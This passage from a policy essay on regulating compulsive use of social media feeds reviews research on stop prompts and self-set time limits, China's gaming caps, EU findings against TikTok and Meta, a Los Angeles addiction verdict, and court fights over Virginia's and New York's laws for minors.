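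Some prompts interrupt scrolling. *Can't Stop* (2026), a field study of short-video apps, compared three prompts over seven days with 104 participants. One was an ordinary pop-up that told people to stop. The other two grew gradually stronger, one through changes to the screen and the other through vibration. The pop-up got people to leave fastest but soon lost its influence on those who ignored it. The vibration interrupted scrolling earlier, but participants thought it less effective as it got stronger. The screen changes took longer to work but kept their good ratings for longer.

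Participants with low self-control benefited most from the pop-up, which is encouraging because they are the people a prompt is meant for. This fits the two-selves model, since a pop-up makes the user decide whether to stop. A week is too short to show whether they would learn to swipe it away, as TikTok's teenagers may have done. The ratings also suggest that a company that tests its prompts by asking users what they like could end up choosing one that interrupts them later.

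The ranked feed is a poor place to put a prompt to stop watching. Clips in which celebrities told Chinese viewers to go to sleep led to more night-time use.

Reminders may not help people who lose track of time as much as one might expect. *r/ADHD* (2026) studies an online community of people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, whose members often speak of "time blindness", or difficulty noticing and estimating how much time has passed. The paper questions whether designers of time-management tools share the community's understanding of the problem. A designer who adds a warning at minute 60 assumes that the user means to stop at a certain time and only needs to know that it has come.

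Having ADHD does not necessarily make someone easier to manipulate. Mildner, Fidel and Stefanidi (2025), in *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD*, gave 135 people an interactive test of deceptive design tricks, known as dark patterns, on a social network. Both groups were poor at recognising the tricks, with no significant difference between them, but participants with ADHD avoided some tricks more often. The test did not include a limit on usage time, so it can't show who would ignore one.

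### Limits that people set for themselves

The best evidence that people want help limiting their phone use comes from an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of them an app that let them set daily time limits for other apps on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so a user couldn't simply raise it while scrolling. Many participants could postpone a limit once they reached it, though some had to wait first.

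Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of social media, browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Nobody paid these participants to cut down, and they would have had no reason to set binding limits if they had been as happy with their viewing as their behaviour implied.

Another group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over about three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that part of ordinary use is habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. On that estimate, the self-set limits removed roughly half of the use that people would rather have avoided.

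The 31 per cent figure depends on the model in a way that the 22-minute figure does not. The participants were adults who had agreed to take part in a study of their phone use, and teenagers might set looser limits or none. Even so, a limit that people chose in advance and could not change in the moment reduced use by about eleven times as many percentage points as TikTok's prompt, which people could remove by entering a passcode.

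Few people may seek out a tool to limit their time on the feed, just as few hid like counts until Meta made hiding them the default. A platform could address this by giving everyone a daily limit from the start and delaying any increase until the next day. Users would still control the limit, but the delay would let them decide on reflection rather than on impulse.

### Caps that the user cannot lift

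China has the longest experience with fixed caps, though for games rather than feeds. From 2019, its rules limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players must register under their real names, and game companies must block minors at other times.

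Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. Their data covered about 7 billion hours of play from more than 2 billion accounts. After the rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before.

The result is weaker evidence against caps than it sounds. The records didn't include players' ages, so a fall among minors could have been offset by a rise among adults, whose playing time isn't capped. The records also tracked accounts rather than people, so someone who moved between accounts would be hard to follow. The study also predates the 2021 rules, which are far stricter. It does show that a national cap, backed by real-name registration, did not produce a reduction large enough to see in the total. To find out whether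 a cap works, a regulator needs data on the people it covers, including those who get around it.

There is even less evidence on feeds. *Addictive online design*, a review published on 11 November 2026 by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, covers what researchers know about the effects of different policy measures and where they disagree. Regulators and courts have already acted despite these disagreements.

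### The European findings

The Commission's finding on TikTok, announced on 6 February 2026, covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. Investigators concluded that constant new videos feed the urge to keep scrolling and put users into "autopilot mode", which is close to the impulsive self in the model. They also concluded that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

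Both are engagement measures that TikTok logs. A ranking system would normally count a visit at 2 a.m. as a success. The Commission wants TikTok to treat the same record as a possible sign of harm. That is sensible as long as someone checks the interpretation, since a teenager who opens the app at that hour may have a friend in another time zone.

The Commission suggests that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. It doesn't specify a number of minutes, so TikTok could propose a break after one hour or three, with or without a button to skip it, and the dispute would be over whether that break was "effective". A regulator could measure effectiveness in minutes of use, as in the comparison of 108.5 with 107 minutes. It could ask for a randomised test showing that the break reduces use among the heaviest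 users by a stated amount.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that the Digital Services Act never uses the term "addictive design", so the case rests on the general duties to assess and reduce risks. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok also pointed to its screen-time controls (Euronews, *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm*, 2026). Cecilia Isola, who studies the Act, told Stokel-Walker that the Commission was unlikely to accept those controls because it had already found them insufficient, and that earlier cases had taken a year or more.

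Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission announced a similar preliminary finding against Meta on 10 July. The February case was still at the preliminary stage when the Commission added the "rabbit hole" finding against TikTok in November, so no platform in Europe is yet under a binding order to limit how long people use it.

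In July, a panel of experts convened by the Commission went further for young children. It recommended that children under 13 have only time-limited access to social media, and only with a parent's permission and supervision or in education, according to Politis' *EU Experts Back No Screens Before Age Three, Social Media from 13*. From 13, children would have more freedom, but only on services that are safe by design.

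### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, personal injury lawsuits have challenged the same designs. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) dates the ruling to 9 June and describes the harm as the result of designing the services to be addictive.

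The verdict is not final. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube had also appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

Even if the verdict stands, it does not require a change to either feed. Damages are set after the harm has happened, so they work like a penalty whose size the company has to guess. An award of $6 million is trivial to Meta or Google, but a thousand similar awards would total $6 billion, and a redesign might then cost less than the lawsuits.

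Companies can also truthfully say that they never set out to addict anyone. The researcher Natasha Schüll told Euronews in May that companies would describe themselves as "intentionally designing to optimise engagement". In the two-selves model, that defence makes no difference to the user, because a company can end up with moreish content without intending to.

### State laws

Virginia's law comes closest to L1. It requires platforms to verify users' ages and to limit anyone under 16 to one hour a day on each service unless a parent agrees to a different amount.

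Virginia's law took effect on 1 January 2026. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had challenged it, and a federal judge blocked enforcement on 27 February because she thought the challenge was likely to succeed. Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, stresses that the order neither repealed the law nor settled whether it is constitutional. Virginia asked a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, to lift the block while the case continued. A divided court refused on 24 August, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026).

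The court heard the appeal itself on 28 October. Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reports that one judge told the state's lawyer the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would uphold the block. The limit was in force for less than two months, too short to learn much about whether it changed how teenagers spent their days.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, restricts minors' access to feeds personalised with information about the user or the device, but doesn't limit how long they can use them. From 25 January 2027, a platform must establish that a user is at least 18 or get a parent's consent before supplying such a feed. The platform also needs separate parental consent to notify a minor about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Search results and posts from accounts a child follows can fall outside the restriction, according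 to *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). NetChoice asked a federal court on 23 November to block the rules before they take effect.

New York's approach may reduce use without capping it, so a child could still spend four hours on posts from friends. If the change had the same effect as the mostly chronological feed in the 2020 experiment, a teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram would spend about 12 minutes less. This is a much smaller cut than Virginia's, but New York's law applies to the part of the product that learns what keeps each person using it.

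Other states restrict whether minors can have accounts at all, and appeals courts have been kinder to those laws.

| State | What the law restricts | Latest step in court |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | More than an hour a day for under-16s, without parental consent | Blocked since February 2026; appeal heard in October |
| New York | Personalised feeds for under-18s, without parental consent | Challenge filed in November 2026 |
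| Ohio | Use by under-16s, without parental consent | Appeals court restored the law in June 2026 |
| Georgia | Access for under-16s | Appeals court rejected a challenge in October 2026 |
| Florida | Children's use of social media | Appeals court lifted a block in October 2026 |

### Evasion, other apps and lost use

A time cap does little if most teenagers evade it. Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, and as many as 85 per cent of young people there have got round the ban, according to a study cited in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. If the same share evaded a one-hour cap, teenagers who would otherwise watch for two hours a day would still average 111 minutes. They would have less reason to evade a cap than a ban, because a cap lets them keep the first hour, but those who want to watch for four hours would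 still have plenty of reason to evade it.

A limit on each service also lets people switch to another when they reach it. Under Virginia's law, a teenager with accounts on three apps could spend three hours a day on them. In the two-selves model, every unwanted item that a cap prevents is a gain because the time is worth more elsewhere. That gain mostly disappears if the user spends the time on another feed with the same design. A shared limit on the phone, where Allcott and colleagues' app ran, would close this gap, but a platform can't enforce one alone.

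The loss of valued use is a more serious objection because it applies even when everyone complies. A one-hour limit applies equally to a maths lesson and a chain of dieting videos. It also applies equally to all teenagers, though one who is isolated at home may depend on the second hour for company. In the model, users whose feed contained nothing compulsive lost nearly a third of their utility to the cut-off. L1 is milder than Virginia's law in this respect, since it stops only recommendations and leaves search, messages and friends' posts available.

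Limits on minutes use time as a proxy for harm. DW quotes Tanya Notley, an expert on digital media literacy at Western Sydney University, who warned against assuming that social media worsens young people's well-being and said a Eurobarometer survey had not shown a link between the two. The Commission's expert panel saw substantially more evidence of a possible harmful association than of benefits. Both can be right, since an association between use and poor mental health doesn't establish which causes the other. Neither view implies that harm begins after sixty minutes.

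A company that has to meet a time cap will also look for other ways to earn money within it. It could show an ad after every five videos instead of every eight, or favour videos that make viewers eager to return the next day. Like the well-being floor in the four-attribute model, a time cap constrains only the quantity it applies to, so L2 would still be necessary for a teenager who spent the permitted hour on dieting videos.

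### Age checks and free speech

To limit minors' use, a platform has to find out who is a minor, which means adults have to prove their age too. To make this less intrusive, New York's final rules require platforms to use outside services and offer a method that doesn't need a government ID. The rules also restrict what companies may do with the information. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) describes one service that scans a user's face or looks up where they have used their email address. An address used with a mortgage lender or an electricity company probably belongs to an adult.

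These methods suit New York's threshold of 18 better than Virginia's or L1's threshold of 16. A 17-year-old has no mortgage to show that they are over 16, and a face scan that easily tells a child from a 40-year-old will often confuse 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds. The platform then has to choose between shutting out older teenagers and letting in younger ones. Under L1's rule for missing data, it would treat anyone it was unsure about as under 16.

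In the United States, free speech may be the deciding objection to time limits. NetChoice argues that Virginia's law curtails minors' ability "to engage in core First Amendment activities on many websites", according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Battles Virginia Over Social Media Time Limits* (2026). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, answers that social media is "addictive and harmful to children", according to MediaPost's *Virginia Renews Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). A time limit doesn't single out any opinion, which should help the state. But it stops a 15-year-old from reading the news or joining a political argument after the first hour, whether or not the feed's design kept them there.

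Courts disagree about how much this matters. The Sixth Circuit let Ohio enforce its parental-consent law, according to ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026). Mike Masnick objected on Techdirt that the majority had relied on alarming stories and ignored evidence that the effects on children are more complicated. The Eleventh Circuit then sided with Georgia and Florida, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) and Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. The outcome seems to depend more on the court than on how severe the law is, since a state in one region can require a parent's permission for any use at all while a judge in another blocks a one-hour limit.

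A law written like L1 would be somewhat easier to defend in court than Virginia's, because it would leave every post available and only stop the platform from choosing the next one. New York's law already makes that distinction, but NetChoice is challenging it, arguing that arranging posts is a form of speech. If the courts accept that argument, a state could have trouble enforcing even a limit that applied only to recommendations. A company could still adopt such a limit voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains only governments.
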